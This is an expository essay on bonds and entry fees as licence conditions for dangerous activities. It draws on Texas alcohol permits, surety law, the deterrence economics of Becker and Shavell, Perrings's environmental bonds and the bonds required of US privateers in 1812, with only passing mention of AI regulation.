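# Bonds and entry fees as licence conditions for dangerous capabilities

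## What a bond and an entry fee are

In licensing, a bond is a promise to pay a fixed sum if the licence holder breaks stated conditions. The applicant gives the promise before the authority issues the licence, and it lapses without payment if the holder complies. An entry fee is a payment for the licence itself, which the authority keeps however well the holder behaves. Governments have required one or both for activities that can do serious harm, including private warfare at sea, oil drilling, coal mining and nuclear power. More recently, bonds and entry fees have become part of the debate over advanced AI chips and AI models.

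### A bar in Texas

A Texas permit for a bar that sells wine and beer is a simple example of an entry fee. The Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission's *TABC Licensing Fees* (2021) listed the fee as $1,900 for two years. Under the Texas Legislature's *Alcoholic Beverage Code*, the owner must send the fee with the application, and the state refunds it only if the commission rejects the application or if local voters ban such sales and the bar has to stop.

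The owner must also file a "conduct surety bond" of $5,000, or $10,000 if the bar is within 1,000 feet of a public school. A conduct bond secures obedience to rules of behaviour, whereas many other bonds secure the completion of a task, such as cleaning up a site. The owner pays a yearly premium to a surety, a company that guarantees the sum, rather than handing over the $5,000 herself. Higginbotham's *Oil and Gas Bonds*, a page by an insurance broker with an interest in selling them, puts the premium for oil and gas operators at 3 to 5 percent of the bond amount. At that rate, the bar would pay $150 to $250 a year for a $5,000 bond. Instead of using a surety, the owner can assign the state a certificate of deposit (money in a fixed-term bank account) or a bank's letter of credit.

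In the bond, the owner agrees not to violate the state's alcohol laws or the commission's rules. She also agrees that the state gets the full amount if it revokes her permit or if a final ruling finds that she broke the code. This wording would let the state collect after a single violation, but under the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission's *Conduct Surety Bonds* rule, the commission seeks the money only when it cancels a permit or when the holder reaches a third violation, with warnings counting towards the three. It sends the owner a written notice, and she has 30 days to ask for a hearing. If she loses or doesn't ask for one, the commission tells the surety or the bank to pay within ten days.

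Permits run for two years, and an owner who stays out of trouble can stop keeping a bond at her second renewal, about four years in. By then she must have run the bar on the same premises for at least three years, with no revocation in the past five years and none pending. The surety has paid out nothing and keeps its premiums. She gets back any deposit she pledged, but the state keeps the fee.

### Three parties and a sum

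US government buyers use the same arrangement with contractors, and their rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), defines the standard terms. In the FAR's *Definitions*, the "principal" is the party whose obligations the bond secures, the "surety" is the party that backs those obligations, and the "obligee" is the party to whom the principal and surety owe the money. In the bar example, these are the owner, the surety company and the state of Texas. The "penal sum" is the most the surety can be required to pay. The forfeiture condition is the event that makes the bond payable.

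Bonds state all this backwards, by creating a debt at signing that good performance later cancels. In the Supreme Court of California case *Cates Construction, Inc. v. Talbot Partners* (1999), a developer, Talbot, had hired a contractor, Cates, to build condominiums in Malibu. Cates and its surety declared themselves bound to pay Talbot $3.9 million, on the condition that if Cates performed the contract promptly and faithfully, "this obligation shall be null and void".

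Bonds differ in how much of the penal sum the obligee can collect. In the Malibu case, the $3.9 million was a ceiling, and Talbot had to prove its losses, which the trial judge put at about $3.1 million. When Texas collects from a bar, it gets the whole $5,000 without proving any loss. The Coalition Provisional Authority's *Registration Requirements for Private Security Companies (PSC)* (2004), rules issued by the US-led occupation government in Iraq, required armed security companies to lodge a refundable bond of at least $25,000. The interior ministry could take all or part of it, in proportion to the breach, and had to consider whether the company had dismissed the person responsible or cooperated with the police.

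The forfeiture condition needs as much care as the sum, as Iraq's later law shows. Under the Official Gazette of Iraq's *Private Security Company Law* (2017), as amended by parliament in 2023, an Iraqi company pays a fee of 100 million dinars and supplies a bank guarantee of 250 million. A foreign company's branch pays 150 million and guarantees a billion. The treasury may take the guarantee if the minister suspends a company's permit and the company fails to fix the cause within 90 days. Bad record-keeping is sufficient grounds for suspension. A different article orders the withdrawal of the permit for much graver acts, such as forming a paramilitary organisation, but in the official English translation that article doesn't mention the guarantee. Read literally, the law lets the treasury take the guarantee over uncorrected record-keeping failures but leaves it unclear whether the treasury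 can take it for the graver acts.

### Why a bond is not insurance

When a surety pays, it can demand the money back from the principal. Cates had signed an indemnity agreement promising this. As the Supreme Court of California explained, a surety only puts its own credit behind the principal, who is still meant to bear any loss in the end. A surety can recover its money without such an agreement, since courts had traditionally granted reimbursement to sureties with no contractual promise of it, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Pearlman v. Reliance Insurance Co.* (1962).

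An insurer takes over the loss in exchange for a premium and has no such claim on its customer. In *Posterity Scholar House, LP v. FCCI Ins. Co* (2023), the Indiana Court of Appeals relied on an older definition of insurance as a contract to indemnify someone against loss from "an unknown or contingent event". Whether a bar obeys the alcohol laws is hardly that kind of event, since the owner largely decides it.

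American courts disagree about whether to treat surety bonds like insurance when deciding what a surety owes the obligee. Colorado's courts hold sureties to the insurer's duty of good faith, while those of California, Texas and now Indiana do not. In the Malibu case, a jury awarded Talbot $28 million in punitive damages for the surety's bad faith. An appeal court cut this to $15 million but upheld the principle, on the ground that surety bonds are insurance, and California's supreme court then struck out the award. This disagreement does not affect the surety's right to recover from the principal, which is what matters for the principal's conduct. A bar owner with insurance against penalties could break the law at the insurer's expense, but one with a bond ends up paying the $5,000 herself, to the surety instead of the state.

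That holds as long as she can pay. Cates was out of business by March 1991, a few months after it walked off the site, and a claim for repayment against a company with no assets is worth very little. Sureties therefore vet applicants. Higginbotham says they look for experience, financial strength and creditworthiness, and may also ask for collateral, meaning assets the principal pledges to secure repayment.

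A catastrophe bond is different from a bond posted as a licence condition. Investors buy it from an insurer or a government, earn interest, and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster, such as a hurricane, occurs. It spreads the cost of an event that neither side controls, so it does not guarantee anyone's conduct, and nobody has to repay the investors for their losses.

### Who bears the loss and who watches

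Regulators often let a licensee choose among several kinds of "financial assurance", which is any proof that money will be available to fulfil a duty or pay for a harm. The choice matters because the instruments differ in who loses money after a breach and who has a reason to monitor the licensee beforehand.

| Instrument | Who pays first | Who bears the loss in the end | Who has reason to watch |
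|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | Nobody: the authority already holds the money | The licensee | The authority alone |
| Letter of credit | A bank, on demand | The licensee, or the bank if the licensee cannot repay | The authority; the bank, for solvency |
| Surety bond | The surety, once the authority establishes its claim | The licensee, or the surety if the licensee cannot repay | The authority; the surety, for solvency and record |
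| Self-bond | The licensee | The licensee, or the public if the licensee is insolvent | The authority alone |
| Liability insurance | The insurer, usually to the injured party | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The insurer, which must price the risk |

Cash is the safest of these for the authority and the most burdensome for the licensee, who loses the use of the money. In Texas, an oil operator that deposits cash in place of a bond also loses the interest, which goes to the state's fund for cleaning up oil fields, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Individual & Blanket Performance Bonds Letters of Credit or Cash Deposits* (2005).

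A letter of credit comes close to cash. The federal rules for coal mines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) accept one only if the bank must pay as soon as the regulator presents its demand. The bank cannot dispute whether the mine broke the rules, but a surety can, and sometimes does. In November 1990, Talbot asked Cates's surety to step in, and the surety replied that Talbot itself had breached the contract by withholding payments. The surety did not begin work on the site until March, and in June a bank foreclosed on the project. Talbot won in court years later, but by then it had lost the building.

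A self-bond is a company's own promise to pay, which a regulator accepts on the basis of the company's financial strength, without a surety or collateral. It provides no money beyond what the company already has. Its track record comes from the American coal industry.

Surety bonds appeal to regulators partly because they give a private company a reason to monitor the licence holder. A surety can refuse an applicant or decline to renew a bond. Either may close a coal mine, because operating without a bond violates the permit under the mining rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. But a surety, unlike an insurer, has a right to repayment from its principal, and this weakens its incentive to monitor. It loses money only when the principal misbehaves and cannot pay it back. If the principal is very rich, the surety can expect to recover every dollar and has little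 financial reason to care what the principal does. An insurer can lose money however rich its customer is, so it has more reason to inspect, though its customer has less reason to be careful.

### Four jobs for one payment

People who propose a fee or a bond do not always say what it is for. It can fund the regulator, screen applicants, deter misconduct or compensate victims, and a fee or bond that does one of these well may do nothing for the others.

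Fees are the usual way to fund a regulator, although this depends on where the money goes. Iraq's amended law credits licence fees to the general treasury, so a higher fee there does not by itself pay for more inspectors. A fee also screens applicants crudely, by turning away anyone for whom the licence is worth less than its price. Iraq raised its fee from 10 million dinars to 100 or 150 million in 2023, which presumably discouraged some small companies. But a fee selects applicants by how much money they have or expect to make, and a company planning profitable abuse can pay as readily as an honest one. A surety's vetting is a better screen because it covers the applicant's record as well as its finances.

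A bond compensates people only if the money reaches those who were hurt. The bar's $5,000 goes to the state, not to a pedestrian run over by a drunk customer. In Iraq, the Coalition Provisional Authority's 2004 rules required the bond, which the ministry could take for breaches of law, and separately required public liability insurance to meet claims against the company. Bonds for a task can come closer to compensation. For example, an oil operator's bond can pay to plug a well the operator has abandoned, which the public would otherwise have to plug.

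The fee does worst at deterrence. Once the bar owner has paid her $1,900, she won't get it back whether she checks every customer's age or serves schoolchildren, so the fee doesn't affect that choice.

The threat of revocation gives an entry fee some deterrent effect. In Texas an alcohol permit is a "purely personal privilege" that the state can take away, and an owner who loses it gets no refund for the unused months. She may also have to pay more to return than to renew. On the 2021 scale, the state's permit for bars that serve spirits cost $5,300 at first issue and $2,650 at renewal, so an owner who had to start again would pay the higher price a second time. But her main loss would be the bar's income, which she would lose even if the permit had been free. The main deterrent is therefore the risk of losing the licence, and it works only if the authority is willing to shut a business down.

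A bond puts a fixed sum at risk without requiring the bar to close. Once that sum is forfeited, the owner has no more bond money to lose unless the authority demands a new bond. Texas does this with a separate instrument, the performance bond. The Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission's *Performance Bonds* rule sets the first bond at $2,000 and requires a holder who forfeits it to file another for $4,000 before getting the licence back.

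For a bar, these sums are at least in proportion to the business. The licensees in the cases ahead could do far more damage, and some have far more money. When does the prospect of losing a bond keep such a licensee from causing harm, and when does it fail? It might fail because the licensee is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay for the harm it may cause and so is indifferent to liability beyond its assets. It might also fail because the licensee is rich enough to forfeit the bond as a cost of business and carry on.

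## When a bond deters and when it does not

Economists usually explain deterrence by comparing the cost of taking care with the penalty for carelessness multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The approach goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968), in which the public decides the size and form of the punishment and how much to spend on police and courts. That spending helps determine the chance of convicting an offender. As Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, the aim is to minimise the total loss from crime and from fighting it, so some crime will remain.

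Amherst College's teaching note *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment* defines the expected penalty as p × f, where p is the chance of capture and f is the penalty. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine therefore weighs the same as a certain fine of $100 for someone who is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome. Catching offenders is expensive, while fines cost society next to nothing because the money only changes hands. A state that wants to deter crime cheaply should therefore raise fines and spend less on police. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, credit Becker with showing that the best fine for risk-neutral offenders therefore takes everything they own. A fine can't take more than that, which is a problem when a licensee could do far more damage than it could pay for.

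### The judgment-proof firm

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) studies people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000, since he loses everything either way. In the model, injurers choose how much care to take, and more care makes an accident less likely but doesn't change its size. Under strict liability, where whoever causes the harm pays for it however careful they were, an injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all. Above that level, care rises with assets. Firms with too few assets also have an incentive to take up activities they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility that has only $100 million to lose and therefore builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

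A simplified version of this model, with a bond added, gives a condition for taking care. A risk-neutral firm takes a precaution if it costs less than

q × d × min(H, A + K)

Here q is the chance that someone enforces payment after an accident, and d is how much the precaution reduces the probability of an accident. H is the harm, A is the firm's assets that a claimant can reach, and K is what the bond adds to them. "Min" takes the smaller of the two amounts, because a claimant can't collect more than the harm or more than the money within reach.

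Suppose a precaution costs $8 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident by 5 percentage points. Payment is 80 percent likely to be enforced, and the firm has $50 million. Skipping the precaution adds only 0.8 × 0.05 × $50 million, or $2 million, to the firm's expected losses, so the firm skips it, even though it would have prevented $50 million of expected harm. The firm would take the precaution only if it had more than $200 million at risk, which requires a bond, K, of more than $150 million. A $20 million precaution would still cost less than the harm it prevents, but the firm would take it only if K were above $450 million.

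Even a full bond of $1 billion deters too little when one claim in five fails. Carelessness then costs the firm $40 million on average, though the expected harm is $50 million. The firm would skip a $45 million precaution that society would want it to take.

A smaller bond can be enough if the forfeiture condition is well chosen. Shavell compared strict liability with the negligence rule, under which injurers pay only if they took less than the proper level of care. Taking proper care therefore frees them from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. As a result, some injurers who can't cover the full harm take proper care under the negligence rule but not under strict liability.

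A conduct bond can deter more, because the authority can collect for a breach before any accident happens. If the $8 million precaution were a licence condition and inspectors had a one-in-four chance of catching a firm that skipped it, a bond of a little over $32 million would be roughly enough to deter this. The firm could post that from its own $50 million. But the authority would need to know which precautions to require and be able to see whether the firm had taken them. Shavell likewise argues that the value of safety regulation in general depends on the regulator's ability to write good rules.

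### Whose money is at risk

When the authority can collect only after an accident, and only up to the harm, a deposit of cash that the firm already owned may not increase the amount available to collect. If a firm with $50 million deposits $30 million with the state, it has $20 million left, and the total available is still $50 million. The deposit helps only if the money would otherwise have been out of reach by the time of a judgment, for example because the firm had paid it to shareholders, pledged it to a bank or spent it.

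A surety bond provides outside money for whoever receives the payment, but it may not deter the firm. Suppose a surety backs the $50 million firm for $150 million. After an accident the surety pays and then asks for its money back, but the firm still has only $50 million to lose. For deterrence, the surety's promise therefore counts towards K only if someone with control over the firm also stands to lose. For instance, the firm's owners might have personally promised to repay the surety, or its parent company might have put up collateral. Alternatively, the surety could insist on the precaution before signing. Similarly, Shavell says that making parent companies or employers liable for an injurer's acts reduces risk to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does.

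Compulsory insurance can make a firm less careful. Shavell imagines a utility with a net worth of $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. Once insured, it may cut back on inspections and training that its insurer can't observe. Without insurance, it would have had its own $200 million at stake and might have paid for both. If insurers can see how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly, compulsory cover leads to the right level of care. If they can't, and the cover is complete, customers in the model take no care at all.

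Few judgment-proof firms would voluntarily buy full cover. If a man with $30,000 bought a $100,000 policy, 70% of his premium would go towards losses he would never have had to bear.

### The firm that can pay

An injurer might not pay for harm because it lacks the money (it is "judgment proof") or because it is unlikely to be caught (it is a "disappearing defendant"). Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticise earlier writers for treating the two terms as synonyms. A bond that ensures the money is available may do nothing to make the injurer more likely to be caught.

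Suppose a firm has $100 billion and could take the same $8 million precaution, but there is only a 10 percent chance that anyone enforces payment. The cause of the accident may be hard to prove, or the firm may be able to outspend its opponents in court. Carelessness then costs it an expected 0.1 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $5 million. This is less than the precaution costs, so the firm is still careless, even though it could pay for the harm a hundred times over. Raising K has no effect, because A is already larger than H.

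A bond helps here only if forfeiture is more likely or faster than a lawsuit, or if the penal sum exceeds the harm. A higher chance of forfeiture can make a fairly small bond effective. Suppose the authority can collect after 80 percent of accidents, including every case the victims would have won in court, and deducts the forfeited amount from any damages the firm later owes. A bond of about $86 million would then be enough to make the precaution worthwhile, which is less than a tenth of the harm and less than a thousandth of the firm's wealth.

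The speed of payment matters because money paid later costs the firm less today. At a 7 percent discount rate, a $1 billion judgment ten years away is worth about $508 million today, which would cut the rich firm's incentive from $5 million to about $2.5 million. If the chance of payment stayed at 10 percent and payment were immediate, the penal sum would have to exceed $1.6 billion, well above the harm.

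Many bonds are no more likely to pay than a lawsuit, and no faster. Building, a British trade magazine, described an employer who brought in a second contractor to finish a job and then claimed the full £160,000 of the first contractor's bond. But the surety had promised to pay only "net established and ascertained damages", so the employer couldn't demand the whole sum automatically. As in the Malibu case, the obligee still has to prove its loss, which it wouldn't have to do under a fixed-sum bond like the Texas bar's.

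In the model, every firm treats any penalty as a cost of business. Wealth beyond H doesn't affect the decision, so companies worth $1 billion and $100 billion have the same incentive if they face the same q. In practice, the richer company may face a lower q because it can afford better lawyers, and it may gain more by skipping precautions. If a precaution delays a product and costs $500 million in lost profit, the penal sum would have to exceed $12.5 billion to make the firm wait, even with q at 0.8. Losing $86 million would also hardly affect the larger company, but it could ruin a small firm, whose owners may fear that more than the average loss suggests.

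Some economists would reply that paying and carrying on is occasionally the right outcome. Giving up $500 million of profit to prevent $50 million of expected harm is a bad trade, provided that $1 billion captures the harm. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, asked whether the rich should pay higher fines. The standard economic answer seems to be no, because the expected punishment should equal the damage, whoever the offender is, so that it prevents only those crimes that do more damage than they are worth to the criminal. Friedman shows that this is a special case of a more general rule that also counts the cost of changing the level of punishment, so the right punishment can be higher or lower than the damage. For a dangerous technology, the argument for letting a firm pay and carry on depends heavily on a correct estimate of H.

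### What tied-up capital costs

In *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, Perrings (1989) gives the yearly cost of a bond to the firm as the interest rate times the sum deposited. The authority receives the interest in his scheme, so the firm's cost becomes public revenue. If the firm receives the interest instead, its cost is the difference between what the firm could have earned by using the money and what the deposit earns.

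Suppose that gap is 6 percentage points. Tying up the extra $150 million from the first example would cost the firm $9 million a year, more than the $8 million precaution, and $45 million over five years. The precaution prevents $50 million of expected harm, so its net benefit is $42 million. If the authority has to hold the money for five years to cover that one risk, the bond may cost more than it is worth. Some of the gap is probably just a reward for risk, which would make the real cost to society lower, but it is unlikely to be zero.

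At the 3 to 5 percent that an insurance broker quotes for oil and gas operators, a $150 million surety bond would cost $4.5 million to $7.5 million a year. But a firm worth $50 million probably couldn't get that rate without handing over collateral, which would tie up capital again.

These costs also affect whether a firm starts a project at all. If a firm expects a project to earn $12 million a year after all other costs, it can support a bond of up to $200 million at 6 percent interest. A larger bond would make the project unprofitable. Perrings considers this an advantage because it lets the authority delay an activity until someone has studied the dangers.

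### Bonds for harm without precedent

The examples so far assume that everyone knows H and d. With a new technology there may be no record from which to estimate either, and firms have little reason to look for bad news. Perrings proposed the bond mainly to make them look. He built on an idea from the early 1970s, a fee on materials equal to the damage they would do if someone disposed of them in the most harmful way. Economists saw it as equivalent to a refundable deposit on a bottle.

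Perrings divides an activity into familiar and novel parts. For the familiar parts, the authority calculates an expected loss from past experience. For the novel parts, it imagines what could go wrong and picks the "focus loss", roughly the worst outcome that would not greatly surprise it. The authority counts that loss in full because nobody knows its probability. For example, a familiar kind of leak with a 2 percent chance of doing $100 million of damage would add $2 million to the basis for the bond, while a novel but believable failure that could cost $1 billion would add the whole $1 billion.

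The authority revises the bond as it learns more. If research led it to lower its estimate of the worst believable loss from $1 billion to $400 million, and it cut the bond by the difference, the firm would save $36 million a year at 6 percent interest. The firm therefore has a reason to fund research until the last dollar spent saves only a dollar in bond costs. The authority can also use the interest it receives to fund its own research. Perrings concedes that firms would tend to play down the dangers in their studies, and that no amount of research would eliminate surprises.

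*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) turned this into a broader scheme. A firm would put money equal to the largest potential damage in escrow and get it back only by proving that the damage had not happened. This moves the burden of proof from the public to the firm. Costanza and Cornwell (1992) thought such a system could make the principle that polluters should pay workable. The principle had been hard to apply because the damage was too uncertain to settle "how much" they should pay and "when". With a bond, the polluter would pay for that uncertainty in advance.

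The main critique came from labour economics, where researchers had studied bonds as a way to stop workers from shirking. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy identified three obstacles in *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1991), a working paper that appeared in a journal as Herriges, Shogren and Govindasamy's *The Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993). The first is moral hazard, where one party exploits the other's inability to see what it is doing. The second is legal restrictions, which may prevent the authority from demanding or keeping a large bond. The third is a liquidity constraint, which means that a firm willing to behave well may be unable to raise the money for the bond.

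Shavell had raised a similar objection to minimum-asset rules. He describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but accidents are so rare that its expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring the operator to have $2 million would exclude some who would gladly pay the $100,000 and might run the plant fairly safely. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) again found that such requirements can make parties more careful but may shut out those with few assets. This exclusion can be measured in the Texas oil industry. Shogren and colleagues considered alternatives, including trust funds. A firm that could build up the fund from its earnings would need less money at the start, but it would also have little to lose in its first years.

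Such requirements have a better record than these obstacles might suggest. James Boyd (2001) reviewed financial assurance rules in the United States and concluded that, although they could be improved, they had on the whole significantly strengthened deterrence, enforcement and cost recovery. Most of those rules deal with fairly familiar kinds of pollution, though, and the remaining problems are harder.

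### Harm that appears late or cannot be traced

Some harm appears only after the authority has returned the bond. Suppose this happens in a third of accidents, and that by then the firm has closed and paid out its $50 million in assets. The chance of enforcing payment falls from 80 percent to about 53 percent, so the bond needed to get the firm to take the $8 million precaution rises from $150 million to $250 million.

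The defenders respond that the bond can be held for longer. Perrings would set each bond according to when the damage might appear, and have the authority reassess it until that date. This protects the public, but at a 6-point gap, tying up $150 million for twenty years costs $180 million. The European Environment Agency has documented long delays in compensating victims of past hazards. For newer technologies, such as nanotechnology and genetically modified crops, it explored bonds alongside "no-fault" schemes that would give victims the benefit of scientific doubt. A no-fault scheme can pay victims sooner, but it won't make a firm more careful unless the firm's contributions depend on its conduct.

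With other kinds of harm, people can see the damage but not who caused it. Shogren and colleagues give the example of farm pollution, where chemicals run off many fields into the same water. If nobody can show which farm was responsible, no farmer expects to lose a bond. Costanza and Perrings' answer is to make the farmer prove that the damage didn't come from his land.

Reversing the burden of proof makes forfeiture more likely, but it may not make farmers more careful, because a careful farmer may be no better able to prove his innocence than a careless one. If e is the chance of losing the bond when the licensee has caused no harm, the incentive to take care depends on q minus e rather than q alone. In the first example, with $200 million at risk and q at 0.8, carelessness cost the firm $8 million. Suppose reversing the burden of proof raises q to 1 but also means that 40 percent of firms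 that caused no harm lose their bonds. Carelessness now costs 0.6 × 0.05 × $200 million, or $6 million, so the firm has less reason to be careful even though it is more likely to forfeit the bond.

Govindasamy's *Environmental pollution control under alternative incentive structures* compares bonds with tournaments, in which polluters' rewards depend on how they rank against each other, and with a "budget balancing" scheme. Bonds typically needed more information than either. They are therefore hardest to run well when the regulator knows least, even though that lack of knowledge is what makes the idea of a bond attractive.

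### Harm that someone intends

The condition for taking care assumes that harm is a side effect of some other activity. A person who wants to cause harm isn't deciding whether to pay for a precaution. If he wants money, a modified form of the theory still applies. Someone who expects to make $300 million by misusing a licence, with an 80 percent chance of losing the bond, has a financial reason to stop only if the bond exceeds $375 million. But a person who wants revenge or a political victory may accept any financial loss to succeed, and a person who expects to die in the attempt won't care about losing the deposit.

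The defenders of environmental bonds have no real answer to attackers who are willing to lose the bond, since they were writing about firms that pollute in the course of business. A bond can still exclude attackers who can't raise the money, and a surety might notice something suspicious about an applicant. It won't exclude an attacker who has a rich sponsor or uses a respectable company as a front. Shavell suggests criminal punishment, especially prison, for people who would not be deterred by the loss of their assets. That would deter some people who don't care about money, but not those who expect to die or escape.

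### Harm that ends the ability to collect

A bond is also little use if the disaster destroys the institutions that would enforce it. A war or a collapse of government could leave nobody able to make a claim, or make the money worthless. In that case q is close to zero whatever the size of the bond. A smaller catastrophe might leave the courts working but still cause far more harm than A + K could cover.

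Perrings offers the best defence here, because his bond has part of its effect before any harm occurs. The firm pays the cost of the bond every year, whether or not anyone will be around to collect the bond, and can reduce that cost by showing that the worst case is not believable. If it can't show this, the cost may stop it from going ahead. The bond therefore gives the firm a reason to investigate and to wait, but a weaker reason to be careful once the activity has started, unless the authority can observe that care and adjust the bond.

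A bond of $10 trillion, however, would cost $600 billion a year at 6 percent, which amounts to a ban. Under Perrings's formula, the authority can ask for less than the full loss, as long as the bond rises with the estimated danger. A $10 billion bond would cost a more manageable $600 million a year, but it would not cover the worst case, and the authority would have to decide how much of the possible loss to leave uncovered.

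Another approach is to collect the bond before a catastrophe, when a licensee breaks a safety rule or narrowly avoids an accident. Proposals for punitive damages after AI near misses follow similar reasoning. Early collection works only for catastrophes preceded by warning signs, and only if inspectors recognise those signs.

### A regulator that seizes or forgives

The authority may have motives other than collecting the right amount from the right firm. An employer who holds a worker's bond can profit by accusing the worker of shirking, and a regulator that keeps forfeited money has a similar temptation. Unjustified seizures raise e, so careful firms lose their bonds too and have less to gain from being careful. Such seizures may also frighten away honest applicants.

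A regulator can also be too forgiving. The licensee might be a large employer, have friends in politics, or supply something the government depends on. Taking a financially weak company's bond could bankrupt it and leave the state with the clean-up. A very rich company might be spared because it can make forfeiture expensive for the regulator by fighting it for years. Licensees who expect leniency behave as if q were lower, whatever the bond's terms.

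The state can send forfeited money to victims or to the general treasury, so that the regulator gains nothing from taking it. It can also publish a schedule of partial forfeitures, which makes it easier to punish a moderate breach without destroying the company. Perrings allows for a separate body to arbitrate between the company and the regulator over the size of the bond, and the same body could rule on forfeiture. That would make it harder for the regulator to seize a bond without justification or quietly forgive a breach. It would also give a company with good lawyers another place to argue, and if the argument lasts as long as a lawsuit, the bond is no longer the faster option.

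## Privateers: bonds for licensed private warfare

A letter of marque was a licence for a private ship to capture enemy vessels in wartime and keep what it took. Without one, the crew were pirates, and their captors could hang them. Both the ships and their crews were called privateers. Governments with small navies liked the arrangement because merchants paid for the ships. The United States had only a handful of frigates when it went to war with Britain in June 1812. By the end of the war in 1815, it had issued at least 1,172 letters of marque to just over 600 ships, according to Kert (2021), in *‘True, Publick and Notorious’*.

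A privateer spent months out of sight of the government that licensed it. Its crew might smuggle, mistreat prisoners, or start a diplomatic quarrel by robbing a neutral ship. The owners therefore had to post a bond before they got the licence.

### The Act of 26 June 1812

The U.S. Congress set the terms eight days after the declaration of war, in *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*. An applicant had to state in writing the ship's tonnage and armament, the intended number of crew, and the name and home of every owner. The owners and the commander then gave a bond to the United States for $5,000, or $10,000 if the ship carried more than 150 men.

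They also needed at least two "responsible sureties, not interested in such vessel". A part-owner's guarantee would have added little, because he already stood to lose the ship. An outsider's guarantee put more money behind the bond, and probably also gave somebody on shore a reason to ask about the captain's character.

The bond required the owners, officers and crew to obey American laws and treaties and the President's instructions, to pay for any damage they did in breach of those rules, and to give up the commission if the President revoked it. He could do so "at pleasure", without giving a reason.

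Besides the bond, the Act relied on prize courts, which were its most important control. A privateer had to bring a captured ship into port before unloading it, and the captors owned nothing until a court "condemned" the ship, meaning it ruled the capture lawful. If the capture lacked just cause, the court could give the ship back. If it lacked even probable cause, the court could also order damages, for which the privateer's owners, its commander and the vessel itself were all liable.

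The commander also had to keep a daily journal and swear to its truth when he reached an American port. Customs officers then counted his men and guns, and he couldn't sail again without their certificate. Officers on American warships could demand to see the journal at sea, and consuls could do the same in foreign ports. A commander who kept no journal or falsified it could lose his commission and owed $1,000, half of which went to the informer, so his crew had a reason to report him. Crew members who committed crimes on board faced the same trials and punishments as navy sailors.

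The Act set no entry fee. The closest equivalent was a 2 percent levy on net prize money, which ships owed only if they made captures. The levy supported wounded privateersmen and the widows and orphans of the dead.

### A fifth of the price of a ship

An average privateer of about 200 tons cost roughly $25,000 to build and fit out, according to *The Business of Privateering*, an account of Baltimore's investors. The smaller bond, $5,000, was about a fifth of that. Investors bought shares in the venture, and their money paid for the bond as well as the guns and supplies.

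Most privateers would have needed only the smaller bond of $5,000. Kert describes the most common type as a schooner of 100 to 200 tons with 80 to 100 men. The Chasseur of Baltimore, one of the most successful, had a crew of 148 when she sailed as a privateer after a refit in December 1813, just under the Act's limit of 150 for the smaller bond. Crew size was a crude measure of the harm a ship could do. The Fair American, at 325 tons, was much larger than average but had a crew of 19, so her owner posted $5,000.

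Prizes could be worth far more. In August 1812 the Comet, another Baltimore ship, captured the Hopewell, which was carrying sugar, coffee and cotton from Surinam. Tabarrok (2007) writes in *The Rise, Fall and Rise Again of Privateers* that the Hopewell's captain had expected the cargo to sell for £40,000 in London. Kert values the prize at $150,000, or thirty times the smaller bond. The Liverpool Packet, a Nova Scotian privateer that sailed under very similar British rules, took at least 50 prizes worth perhaps a million dollars in all, or about $20,000 each.

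Owners would gladly have forfeited a $5,000 bond to keep an unlawful prize like the Hopewell, but the prize court stopped them because it could hand the whole ship back. The bond mattered more for misconduct that a prize court might never hear about, such as stealing a neutral captain's money at sea and letting him go. Such a theft might bring in a few hundred dollars, so a modest chance of losing $5,000 could outweigh the gain.

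The bond was also useful when the owners had no money left to pay damages. If a court awarded damages against a privateer that had since sunk, and its owners had put everything they had into the ship, the claimant could still recover damages from two solvent sureties, but only up to the penal sum.

Not every owner was rich. Only 27 percent of American privateers made more than one cruise, and Kert suspects that many never earned back their investment. Losing $5,000 would have hurt a small syndicate with one unlucky ship much more than the owners of the Comet.

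### The Fly and the George

Prize courts worked best when someone argued that a capture was unlawful, but smugglers arranged captures that no one would challenge. American law banned the import of British goods, but the 1812 Act made an exception for goods that a privateer had captured and a court had condemned. A merchant could therefore load a ship with British cloth, arrange for a friendly privateer to "capture" it, and have the court condemn the cloth, which made it legal merchandise. Courts called this a collusive capture.

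The best-documented case in the history of the bond began in January 1814, when the Fly, a 39-ton privateer from Portland, Maine, found the schooner George at anchor off Grand Manan, a British island near the border. The George was supposedly on her way to Havana. She surrendered without resistance, and the Fly's men brought her into Ellsworth, where the customs collector seized her.

Justice Joseph Story heard the appeal over the ship and cargo in *The George* (1814) in the federal circuit court in Massachusetts, and he found the whole voyage odd. The Fly's crew were working for $20 a month and had signed away any share in prizes, which Story had never seen before. Privateersmen normally got a full share of the prizes, often with a bonus, and men without a share had little reason to risk their lives. The George had only two seamen and a cook for ordinary duties on a winter voyage to Cuba.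 She had orders to meet a naval convoy but had gone to an undefended harbour instead. After the capture, the Fly's men put everyone but the George's captain ashore, where they could have raised the alarm, and so gave up the government's bounty on prisoners.

None of this was conclusive, but James Crocker, a witness with no stake in the case, gave evidence of collusion that Story thought decisive. Story upheld the district court's order giving the ship and cargo to the United States, and the Supreme Court later agreed.

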